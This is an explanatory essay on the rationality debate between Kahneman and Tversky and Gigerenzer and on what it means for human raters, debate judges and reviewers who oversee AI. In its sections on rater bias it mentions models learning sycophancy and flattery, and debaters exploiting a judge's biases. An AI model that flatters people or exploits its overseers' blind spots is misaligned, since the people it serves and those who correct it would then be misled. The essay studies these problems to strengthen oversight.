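# The great rationality debate and human judgment in AI oversight

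## The rationality debate and the work of human overseers

The great rationality debate is a dispute in psychology about the shortcuts people use to make judgments and decisions. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who began publishing on the subject in the early 1970s, studied these shortcuts through the errors they produce. Gerd Gigerenzer, their best-known critic, has argued since about 1990 that many of these errors count as errors only because the experimenters chose the wrong standard, and that simple rules often work well in the settings where people use them. Economists and philosophers have also taken sides, partly because the debate bears on how far governments should protect people from their own decisions.

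The rationality debate now matters to developers of AI systems because they rely on human judgment to train their systems, check them and approve their output. An overseer is anyone whose judgment serves one of those purposes, whether a rater who scores outputs, a judge who decides a debate between two systems, or a reviewer who checks finished work. Overseers are often short of time and may know less about the task than the system does, so they fall back on shortcuts. The two schools give different accounts of when these shortcuts fail.

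### Heuristics and norms

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tied heuristics to "natural assessments", which people make routinely as they perceive events or take in messages. For example, people assess how closely a person resembles a stereotype and how easily instances of something come to mind. Someone who has to estimate a probability may rely on one of these assessments rather than work out the probability itself. Judging by resemblance is the representativeness heuristic, and judging by ease of recall is the availability heuristic.

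Gigerenzer's school writes its heuristics as explicit procedures. Each has rules for searching through information, stopping the search and deciding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains. Take-the-best, for instance, chooses between two options on the most reliable feature that separates them and ignores the rest.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated norm, the standard a researcher uses to score judgments. An answer that is an error under one norm may be sensible under another. Tversky and Kahneman took their norms from logic, probability theory and the theory of rational choice. The main dispute became whether those norms fit the questions they asked, and their question about a fictitious woman named Linda became the test case.

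### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the undergraduates whether it was more likely that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and takes part in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option.

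Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability that Linda is both things therefore cannot exceed the probability that she is a bank teller, whatever else is true of her:

P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

This is the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman called its violation the conjunction fallacy. They attributed it to representativeness, meaning that people judged probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. One group ranked a longer list of statements about Linda by probability, and another ranked them by how well she fitted each. The two groups' average ranks correlated at 0.98.

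An obvious objection is that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case they made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions that made this reading less natural, then turned to a different problem about a health survey of adult men. They asked people how many of the men had suffered a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had suffered one.

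| Task | Share breaking the conjunction rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable statement | 85% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Linda: rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 82% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Linda: rate "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" against the conjunction | 57% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Linda: choose which statement to bet on | 56% | Tversky and Kahneman |
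| Linda: nine-point scale, graduate students with statistics courses | 36% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Health survey: estimate percentages | 65% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Health survey: estimate how many of 100 men | 25% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Health survey: the same, after first estimating how many are over 55 | 11% | Tversky and Kahneman |

Expertise in the subject did little to prevent this error. In the same article, 103 physicians ranked how likely a patient was to have various symptoms, and on average 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom. Almost all of those the researchers asked said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

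In the health survey, asking for numbers of people instead of percentages removed most of the errors. The same change works for the Linda problem. In the frequency version, participants imagine 100 people who fit Linda's description and say how many are bank tellers and how many are both bank tellers and active feminists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a change of this kind cut errors from 77% to 27% in a 1988 study by Klaus Fiedler.

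Both sides accept this drop but explain it differently. Tversky and Kahneman argue that counting individuals helps people see that one group is contained in the other. Resemblance still influences them, but they notice the rule in time to correct themselves. Gigerenzer attributes the errors to the word "probable", which in ordinary English can also mean plausible or well supported by the evidence. A participant who has just read a character sketch may reasonably assume that the experimenter wants it used, and so answer the question of which statement the sketch supports. In his view, "how many" doesn't have this ambiguity, so people apply the rule they already knew.

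Kahneman and Tversky later ran an experiment that bears on which account is right, described in Collins's notes on the dispute, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Stanford students read that 1,000 women fitted Linda's description and estimated how many held various jobs. Of those who estimated both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Other students saw only one of the two categories, and those who saw feminist bank tellers gave significantly higher numbers than those who saw bank tellers. If an ambiguous word were the only cause of the error, the frequency wording should have removed it from the second comparison too.

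Gigerenzer replied that no student in the separate groups had given contradictory answers. That is correct, but it doesn't explain the higher estimates. Kahneman and Tversky answered that by the same reasoning no drug trial could show that one drug works better than another, since no patient takes both. On this point their argument was stronger. The separate-groups design is also closer to ordinary work, where people seldom see a claim next to a broader version of it. A reviewer who reads one detailed, plausible account of why a program failed is in the same position as the student who saw only feminist bank tellers.

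Later experiments lowered the error rates by other means. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports significantly fewer violations when participants had mild incentives to answer correctly, and far fewer when they could consult one another. Groups of three did markedly better than groups of two. The 85% figure comes from undergraduates who worked alone with no incentive to answer correctly, so a team of reviewers who talk to each other may do much better.

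### The exchange of 1991 to 1996

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning, including the one in the Linda problem, violate no law of probability, because statisticians disagree about what probability is. For a frequentist such as Richard von Mises, a probability is a relative frequency in a long series of events, so the word has no meaning for a single case. On this argument, psychologists who count a judgment about one person or one answer as an error are applying one school's view as if all statisticians shared it.

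Gigerenzer's main evidence concerned overconfidence. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and stated their confidence in each answer. After every 50 questions, they also estimated how many they had got right. In the first experiment, with 80 people, average confidence was 67% but only 52% of the answers were correct, the usual sign of overconfidence. The same people estimated that they had answered 52% correctly, and the actual figure was 53%. A second experiment, with 97 people, showed the same pattern, though participants slightly underestimated how many they had got right. Gigerenzer concluded that people can tell a single case from a long-run frequency, and that the bias came from comparing the two.

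Kahneman and Tversky replied in *Psychological Review* in 1996, in unusually sharp terms. They accepted the overconfidence result but denied that it counted against their position. They said they had long distinguished between an inside view, which works from the details of the case, and an outside view, which treats the case as one of a class with a known record. People, they argued, tend to take the inside view and neglect the statistics. To defend judging single-case probabilities, they gave the example of a surgeon who tells patients she is 99% confident of a full recovery but is right only 75% of the time. Her patients have a grievance even if von Mises was right that probability doesn't apply to single cases. Collins calls the philosophical question an impasse but finds Kahneman and Tversky's position more useful in practice. That seems right for oversight, because someone acts on a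 reviewer's stated confidence, and a mismatch between that confidence and the reviewer's record causes problems under any theory of probability.

In a reply in the same issue, Gigerenzer denied having claimed that frequency wordings make every illusion vanish, and shifted the argument to the heuristics themselves, which he said were so vague that they "explain everything and nothing". On this criticism, representativeness is a label for a result and can't be used to predict a new one. He argued that psychology needed models of the process precise enough to predict when people go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky answered in a postscript that much good psychology works with principles that do not specify every case, and pointed to the Gestalt rules of perception, which had outlasted early attempts to model them.

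This last disagreement matters most to anyone who designs oversight. A designer who knows only that people judge by resemblance has reason to worry about persuasive but wrong outputs, but can't predict which raters will accept which ones. A precise model would make those predictions possible, if people actually follow it.

The debate got its name a few years later from Tetlock and Mellers (2002), whose *The Great Rationality Debate* reviewed a volume edited by Kahneman and Tversky and divided the controversy in two. The empirical part is about how far the errors survive incentives, practice and more natural questions. The normative part concerns critics who accept the findings but deny that they show mistakes. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, credits the name to the psychologist Keith Stanovich in 2011, nine years after Tetlock and Mellers used it. The rival name "rationality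 wars" comes from the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop, whose *Ending the Rationality Wars* tried to dissolve the dispute.

### Cues, bias and noise

Both schools need a way to describe what an overseer sees. A cue is a visible feature that a person uses to infer something hidden. An answer's length, its confident tone or the presence of a citation may each serve as a cue to whether it is correct. The idea goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who described perception as inference from cues that are only loosely tied to the things people want to know about. Brunswik measured the tie as a correlation. Gigerenzer's school generally uses a simple ratio for choices between two options:

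cue validity = R / (R + W)

Here R is the number of right inferences and W the number of wrong ones, counting only pairs that the cue distinguishes. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and in 40 pairs exactly one answer contains a citation. If the answer with the citation is correct in 30 of those 40 pairs, the cue's validity is 30/40, or 0.75. The other 60 pairs do not count because the cue does not distinguish between their answers. A cue with a validity of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and one with a lower validity favors the wrong answer more often than the right one. A cue's validity depends on the environment, so it can change even if the rater's habits stay the same.

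To see how a rule that ignores information could ever beat one that uses it all, it helps to split error into parts. Suppose that someone predicts an outcome Y, which equals a true value r plus random scatter with variance σ². The prediction, Ŷ, also varies, for example with the sample of cases from which the person learned. When that variation is independent of the scatter in the outcome, the average squared error is:

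E[(Y − Ŷ)²] = (E[Ŷ] − r)² + Var(Ŷ) + σ²

The first term is the square of the statistical bias, the distance between the average prediction and the true value. The second is the variance of the predictions around their average. The third is irreducible noise, scatter in the outcome, which no judge can remove. In writing on human judgment, "noise" usually means the second term, the scatter between judgments.

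Suppose an answer's true quality is 6 on a ten-point scale. Raters in one group always give it a 7, so their squared error is 1, ignoring irreducible noise. Raters in a second group are right on average, but their scores have a standard deviation of 2, so their expected squared error is 4. A single rater from the first group is therefore the better choice. With the average of nine independent raters, the second group is better, because its expected squared error falls to 4/9, or about 0.44, while the first group's stays at 1. Averaging reduces scatter but not the error that judges share, so shared, or systematic, error is the harder problem for oversight.

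Gigerenzer's school uses the formula to defend heuristics. When there are few examples to learn from, a flexible method fits accidental patterns in the data, which increases its variance. A rigid rule may have more bias but a smaller total error. This statistical bias, the distance from a true value, differs from cognitive bias, which is a departure from a norm. The norm may require only that a person's judgments be consistent with each other. The Linda answer, for example, breaks the conjunction rule even though there is no fact about whether Linda works in a bank. A person can show a cognitive bias in one exercise and predict well in another, or reason coherently from a badly wrong estimate.

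As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the formula holds for squared error but fails when every miss counts the same. This limit matters for yes-or-no verdicts. On a question that misleads most people, adding judges makes the majority verdict less likely to be correct. If each of three judges independently has a 40% chance of deciding such a question correctly, their majority is right only about 35% of the time.

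### Three jobs for human judgment

Ratings are the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to shape the behaviour of language models. The model produces two or more outputs for the same request, and a rater marks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output raters prefer. A common version gives each output a score, s, and fits the scores so that

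P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and an output that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then train the original model to produce outputs with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting behaviour. Raters never see most of the outputs that this stage rewards. Random differences between raters tend to average out over many comparisons, but the model learns to satisfy preferences that raters share, such as a preference for confident prose.

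Ratings can work when people cannot do a task themselves but can recognise success. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot's backflip, and proposes debate for tasks that are too hard to judge directly. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. One system's win is the other's loss. If the question is where to go on holiday, and one system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, the first can point out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second can reply that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that he or she can settle, rather than survey every destination.

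The proposal rests on the claim that, in such a contest, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge that can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes problems far beyond those whose answers such a judge could check alone. In their first experiment, the judge was a software classifier. It named a handwritten digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When two debating programs chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit fixed in advance, the judge chose the true digit in 88.9% of cases.

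Neither result settles how well people will do as judges. Irving and colleagues themselves worried that human judges show belief bias, the tendency to weigh an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. One remedy they listed was a majority vote among several judges, which helps only on questions where most judges don't make the same mistake.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In the basic version, the experimenters assign the answer, which may be false, while in open consultancy the system chooses it. The comparison shows how much the opponent in a debate adds.

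The third job, review, is the most familiar. A person receives finished work from an AI system, such as a change to a program, a reading of a medical scan or a draft report, and accepts it, corrects it or sends it back. The reviewer usually has no opponent to point out flaws and often has no second version to compare. Unlike a wrong rating, which is one among thousands, a wrong approval takes effect at once. Reviewers are also susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output and give too little weight to contrary evidence.

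In all three jobs, the practical question is which account of the overseer's judgment predicts where oversight fails. Suppose raters keep preferring longer answers. If this is a bias of the kind Tversky and Kahneman described, it should appear in experts as well as novices and persist when length has nothing to do with quality, and developers will have to correct for it or stop relying on raters for the decision. If it is a heuristic that fitted human writing, where length often reflected effort, raters should do well wherever that link still holds and go wrong where a model can produce long answers without effort. They should also improve once they have better cues and a chance to learn from results.

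## The view that overseers are predictably biased

Psychologists in the heuristics-and-biases programme, the research tradition that Tversky and Kahneman founded, can explain why raters keep preferring longer answers. They accept that people judge well much of the time, but claim that people's errors tend to run in the same, known direction. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman illustrated this with eyesight. Distant objects look less sharp than near ones, so people use sharpness to judge distance. The rule usually works, but people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. Anyone who knows the rule and the weather can therefore predict the direction of the error.

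Oversight makes predictable bias a worse problem, because a model trained on ratings shifts toward whatever raters reward, including what they reward by mistake. Holders of this view therefore need to show only that most raters share a small error, not that overseers are irrational or even often wrong.

### Four biases in rating

The most general of the proposed mechanisms is attribute substitution, in which a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one instead, usually without noticing. Judging Linda's job by resemblance is one case. Suppose a rater has three minutes to decide which of two answers about a drug interaction is more accurate, but checking the pharmacology would take half an hour. One answer is fluent and confident, the other is clumsy and hedged, and the rater can tell at once which sounds more like a doctor. The rater then records that judgment as the accuracy rating.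 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when these make them less sceptical and more inclined to over-rely on the system. Developers could test for substitution much as Tversky and Kahneman did with Linda, by asking one group which answer is more accurate and another which sounds more expert. If the two sets of ratings nearly match, the first group was probably judging how expert the answers sounded.

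Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one has already seen. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65. Similarly, a rater who would have given an output a 5 may give it a 7 after seeing that an automatic grader gave it an 8. If all the raters see the same grader's score, their scores all shift in the same direction.

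Belief bias affects how people rate reasoning. Suppose a model's output contains this argument: all sedatives carry a warning label, this drug carries one, so this drug is a sedative. The argument is invalid because other drugs carry warnings too. A rater who knows that the drug is a sedative may still mark the reasoning as sound, and the reward model then learns to give high scores to bad arguments for familiar conclusions.

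Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already thinks, acts earlier, while the rater is still gathering evidence. A rater who likes the first paragraph of an answer may search for a page that supports the answer and stop after finding one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found a related preference in existing training data, where people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's own views. This is one source of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

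### Why shared error is worse than noise in training

Averaging leaves shared error untouched. Training goes a step further, because the developers optimise the model against whatever is left.

Suppose that raters compare answers with lists to answers without them, and that lists make no difference to quality. If the raters are careless and click at random, the share of choices favouring lists approaches 50% as ratings accumulate, and the reward model learns no preference. If the raters share a mild taste for lists and choose them 65% of the time, more ratings give a more precise estimate of that taste, which the reward model treats as a difference in quality. Under the usual formula for preferences, a 65% share corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 points.

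The next stage can turn this gap into something much larger. Let β be the weight of the penalty for straying from the model's starting behaviour. If everything else about the answers is equal and training reaches its ideal end point, then

odds of a list after training = odds before training × e^(gap/β)

A model that used lists in 10% of its answers would use them in about 98% after training with β at 0.1, but in only about 17% with β at 1. The damage therefore depends on how hard developers optimise as well as on how biased the raters are.

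Irving and colleagues noted the same limit in passing, writing that a model which learns to reproduce human answers can't go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors.

### How the worry entered AI safety

The paper that proposed debate was among the first in AI safety to draw on this psychology in detail. In a section titled "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. A debate follows only one line of argument, so the honest reply may rest on premises that both AI systems accept but the judge rejects. The theoretical result about debate implies that a good enough judge would overcome this problem, but Irving and colleagues left open whether people are good enough.

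Irving and colleagues drew several of their remedies from experiments on belief bias. Keith Stanovich and Richard West had shown in 1997 that measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who is prone to it, so developers could give some judges more weight than others. Instructions that direct people to what is known, rather than what they believe, had raised scores on science tests. Two studies found that time pressure influenced belief bias, and a third did not. Irving and colleagues also expected well-trained debaters to influence the judge's belief bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

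*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, extended the argument to all training on human answers. Irving and Askell expected people's direct answers to reflect mostly fast, heuristic judgment, whereas developers want them to reflect slow deliberation too. A system trained on those answers may have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer, so it can mislead people without intending to.

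Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. Judges who are biased but adjust when a debater points out the bias could end up with unbiased debates, while judges who welcome whatever supports their bias would reward debaters for exploiting it. Debate would then work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. Since nearly everyone is biased, their account makes it important whether a judge changes course when someone exposes the error. They called this model only an intuition, and proposed experiments in which people play the AI systems' parts, so that research on judges need not wait for better models.

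A more recent paper that Irving co-wrote, *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, May 2026), names five bottlenecks in human supervision: "biased and context-sensitive judgement", contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of verifying work that requires more expertise than the supervisor has. Bias is only part of the problem it describes, since even a perfectly unbiased rater can't check a proof they can't follow.

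*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, puts the claim about bias more strongly. It holds that distortions psychologists know from other tasks contaminate the feedback used to train production systems. These include anchoring, preferences that shift when an irrelevant option appears, and searches that stop at the first acceptable option. The proposal adds that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgments of open-ended text, so the contamination is an inference from other tasks, though a reasonable one. The proposal cites both Kahneman and Gigerenzer for "systematic distortions" in judgment, but Gigerenzer would be unlikely to accept that description of his work.

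The same worry applies beyond rating to one plan for making advanced AI safe, which is to have AI agents do much of the safety research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this research includes many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The results would then contain undetected errors, and people could approve a dangerous system because its safety assessment was convincing, even if no AI agent had tried to sabotage the work.

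### Biased raters or an exaggerating reward model

A model that writes long, flattering or vague answers may have learned to do so from biased raters, or the reward model may have exaggerated a slight pattern in the raters' choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these explanations by testing people and reward models on the same pairs of answers.

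The researchers studied five features. For each one, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers in the final pair had therefore been rewritten by the model, and they differed mainly in that feature. People compared 100 such pairs for each feature, and the majority of three judgments decided each pair. The researchers also gave the pairs to four reward models and three commercial language models acting as evaluators. They then retrained the reward models on extra examples that counted against the feature.

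| Feature | What the rewriter added | Change in reward models' conflict with human majorities after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Wordy phrasing | −3.4 points |
| Structure | List formatting | +4.7 points |
| Jargon | Needless technical terms | −17.1 points |
| Sycophancy | Praise for the user and agreement | +3.8 points |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | −22.8 points |

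Before retraining, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and for vagueness. People were slightly less likely to choose an answer that had more of a given feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36). On this evidence, people are better at discounting padding and vague language than the models meant to predict their preferences.

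The conflict rate needs careful interpretation because the majority vote of three people is a noisy standard. If each person has a 70% chance of choosing the better answer in a pair, the majority will choose it only about 78% of the time, so a reward model that always chose it would still conflict with the majority about 22% of the time. The opposite signs of the two correlations are harder to explain as noise.

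Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, raters preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The comparisons don't show whether raters liked the lists or whether better answers happened to contain them, and a reward model may learn to reward lists in either case.

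Jargon is the more informative case because people liked it less in the controlled pairs than in the training data. Perhaps jargon in ordinary answers goes along with real expertise, which raters were right to reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people notice a feature more easily when nothing else differs. If so, raters may still be misled by jargon in ordinary work, and the controlled pairs make their judgment look better than it is.

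Lists are the only feature for which people share the blame with reward models, if preferring them is a fault at all. The reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time but disagreed with the human majority in only about one case in eight. People and reward models chose the flattering answer about equally often but disagreed on about 41% of the pairs, so similar averages can hide a good deal of disagreement about particular answers.

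For these five features, then, much of the fault lies in the reward model. But the experiment can't show that raters are generally free of error, because it treats the human majority's preference as correct. If most people prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, a reward model that does the same would count as perfectly calibrated.

### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful or distressing work changes what raters prefer over time, which would make working conditions a source of shared error. They distinguish a rater state shift, which is a lasting change in a rater's attention or emotional condition, from a rater state confound, which arises when that change affects the recorded preference. The reward model then learns from labels given in a mixture of states. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing answer over a more useful one 50% of the time,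 and exhausted raters do so 70% of the time. If 40% of the labels come from exhausted raters, the soothing answer is chosen in 58% of comparisons, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't lower that figure.

Shared conditions may also make raters' errors correlated. The usual approximation for the number of independent judgments that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

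where ρ is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 raters are worth about nine. Checks that compare raters with one another won't reveal the problem, because raters under the same strain agree.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would look for traces of this in models' outputs. They expect a response that validates the user's feelings early and strongly, and spends much of its length doing so before offering any advice. They plan to score publicly available models on wording, the order of a response's parts, and safety features. They state five predictions, with thresholds for effect size, and note which ones require companies' private data.

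They have not yet measured anything in raters or models, and they acknowledge that the signature still needs validation. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who review harmful material, and much less comes from people who rank model outputs. Even a clear positive result would leave the cause uncertain, since rested raters may also like validating responses. A more direct test would give the same raters comparable pairs of outputs at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a spell of moderation work.

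### Correcting, modelling or replacing the rater

If overseers err in predictable ways, developers can try to reduce those errors. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), who review biases relevant to advanced AI, call for more research on reducing or eliminating bias where the stakes are high. They chose which biases to review by perceived relevance because no comprehensive scientific classification exists, which lends some support to Gigerenzer's complaint about vagueness. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, proposes experiments on some possible remedies. These would test whether raters do better when they discuss their preferences before rating, and whether extra time to reflect is worth the smaller number of ratings it allows.

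Developers can also leave the raters as they are and correct for their errors afterwards. AISI suggests giving more weight to confident judgments and less to raters whose confidence doesn't match their accuracy. This works only if confident raters are more often right. A fluent false answer may make raters both more confident and more often wrong, and the weighting would then favour the mistake. Statistical models of rater error are a more ambitious version of the same idea. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead corrected the reward models by retraining them, which reduced average conflict with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% and left scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, essentially unchanged. But someone first had to name each feature and decide that it was a fault. For structure and flattery, which the reward models had favoured no more than people did, the correction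 went too far and conflict rose.

The most drastic option is to have an AI system do the judging. In the same experiment, however, the commercial models acting as evaluators chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that moving to AI feedback, which is cheaper, also makes it harder to rely on human feedback to correct a model. AISI's agenda includes a compromise in which AI systems assist the rater, but people may ignore good help or follow bad help uncritically.

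### The objection that biases are artefacts of wording

All of these remedies assume that laboratory biases carry over to real work. Critics reply that many of these biases come from the way experimenters phrase their questions. *Irrationality* (Samuels and Stich, 2015) describes their best evidence besides the Linda problem, a question that researchers put to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. The question asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people roughly 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill. Only 18% came close, and 45% said 95%. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby asked other participants the same question in terms of numbers of people, 76% got it right.

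Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that judgments of frequency also show large systematic biases, and pointed to experiments in which separate groups see different versions of a question, as in their count version of the Linda problem. In an older experiment of theirs, which also used separate groups, participants read short descriptions of people and judged how likely each was to be an engineer. One group was told that the descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. For a man whose description gave no hint of his job, the median answer was 50% in both groups, although the mix of engineers and lawyers implied 30% in the first group and 70% in the second. A critic can still object that participants thought they were being asked how strongly the description suggested an engineer, in which case 50% is a sensible answer.

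The two explanations have the same immediate consequence for someone who trains a model. Raters compare one pair of responses at a time and choose which is "better" or "more helpful", words at least as ambiguous as "probable". A rater who takes "accurate" to mean "authoritative" produces the same wrong label as one who understands the word but answers an easier question instead. If the critics are right, a better rating form could prevent such labels in future, but the reward model has already been trained on the existing ones.

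## The view that overseers use shortcuts suited to their surroundings

Gigerenzer's school would recommend more than a better rating form, because its members don't regard a shortcut as a fault in the person who takes it. They build on Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people usually settle for the first option that is good enough rather than search for the best one, a strategy he named satisficing. Simon compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Gigerenzer concludes that judging whether a decision was rational requires studying the environment as well as the mind.

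Many defenders of shortcuts think they save time but sacrifice some accuracy. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that using less information can make a judgment more accurate, even when the extra information is free and there is plenty of time. They call these cases less-is-more effects. A reviewer with a whole afternoon to spare should drop shortcuts if they only save time, but may do worse by weighing everything if less-is-more effects are common.

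### Take-the-best, tallying and fast-and-frugal trees

Take-the-best, the school's best-known heuristic, has three steps:

1. Look up cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that favours one option over the other.
3. Choose that option.

If no cue separates the options, the person guesses. Suppose a reviewer knows four cues and has two answers to a tax law question, exactly one of which is correct.

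| Cue | Validity | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage it quotes is in the statute | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Its arithmetic is right | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| It includes a worked example | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| It is the longer answer | 0.55 | No | Yes |

The reviewer checks the quotations first. Both are genuine, so she moves on to the arithmetic, finds a mistake in B and chooses A. She never looks at the last two cues.

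Tallying gives every cue the same weight and picks the option with more cues in its favour. Here it picks B, by three cues to two. A third procedure weights each cue by its log odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), where v is the cue's validity. The four weights are 2.20, 1.10, 0.41 and 0.20. This procedure picks A, because A's lead on arithmetic (1.10) outweighs B's lead on the last two cues (0.61). If the cues are independent once we know which answer is correct, no procedure can do better.

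Take-the-best made the same choice with half the cues because each weight is larger than all the later weights combined. Such cues are noncompensatory, meaning that the weaker ones can never outweigh a stronger one, even together. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a proof that take-the-best is optimal when the cues are independent and their log odds follow this pattern. If the worked example and the length each had a validity of 0.7, their combined weight would be 1.69, and the reviewer who stopped at the arithmetic would have picked the less likely answer. Stopping early also distorts confidence, since A is 75% likely to be correct given the arithmetic alone but only 62% likely given all four cues.

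A fast-and-frugal tree suits a reviewer who has a single piece of work and nothing to compare it with. It is a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can decide the outcome. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes one for patients admitted with a heart attack. A patient whose systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is at low risk. For an older patient, the doctor checks for sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat, which indicates high risk. This tree classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. A software team could write a similar tree for an AI system's changes to a program. The reviewer would first ask whether a change touches payments or logins, then whether it alters any existing tests. If the answer to either question is yes, the reviewer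 examines the change in full. Otherwise, the reviewer approves it if the tests pass.

### Why ignoring information can raise accuracy

In the tax example, the reviewer already knew how valid each cue was. Real reviewers have to learn this from experience, which can give a simple rule an advantage.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the reason with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves matched the samples better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree four, best predicted new observations. They then invented a location whose true temperature pattern was a cubic curve. A quadratic curve can't take that shape, so its predictions were biased. It still predicted better than a tenth-degree curve, because the tenth-degree curve's higher variance outweighed its lack of bias.

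A new rater who has seen 30 graded pairs of answers has the same problem. Each of four cues can favour the first answer, the second or neither, which makes 81 possible combinations, and the rater has seen at most 30 of them. She would have only a handful of cases from which to learn how much the arithmetic matters once the quotation has checked out. To use take-the-best, she only has to rank the cues, judging each on its own. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) treats tallying as equal weights and take-the-best as weights that double with each step up the ranking, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Neither set of weights takes account of how the cues overlap.

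Gigerenzer and Brighton tested whether take-the-best succeeds because it ignores overlap between cues. They compared it with a "greedy" version that re-ranks the remaining cues after each step by how well they work given the cues already used. The greedy version always fits known cases at least as well, but in a test on city populations it predicted new cases less accurately.

They also ran both versions in two artificial environments. Take-the-best did better in one and worse in the other, where the cues were independent and noncompensatory. The worse result is surprising because those conditions seem to favour take-the-best most. Take-the-best had no statistical bias in either environment, and variance explained nearly all of the difference. Noncompensatory cues ensure that take-the-best can represent the right choices, but a rival method may still learn them more reliably from a small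 sample.

### Tests against regression and machine learning

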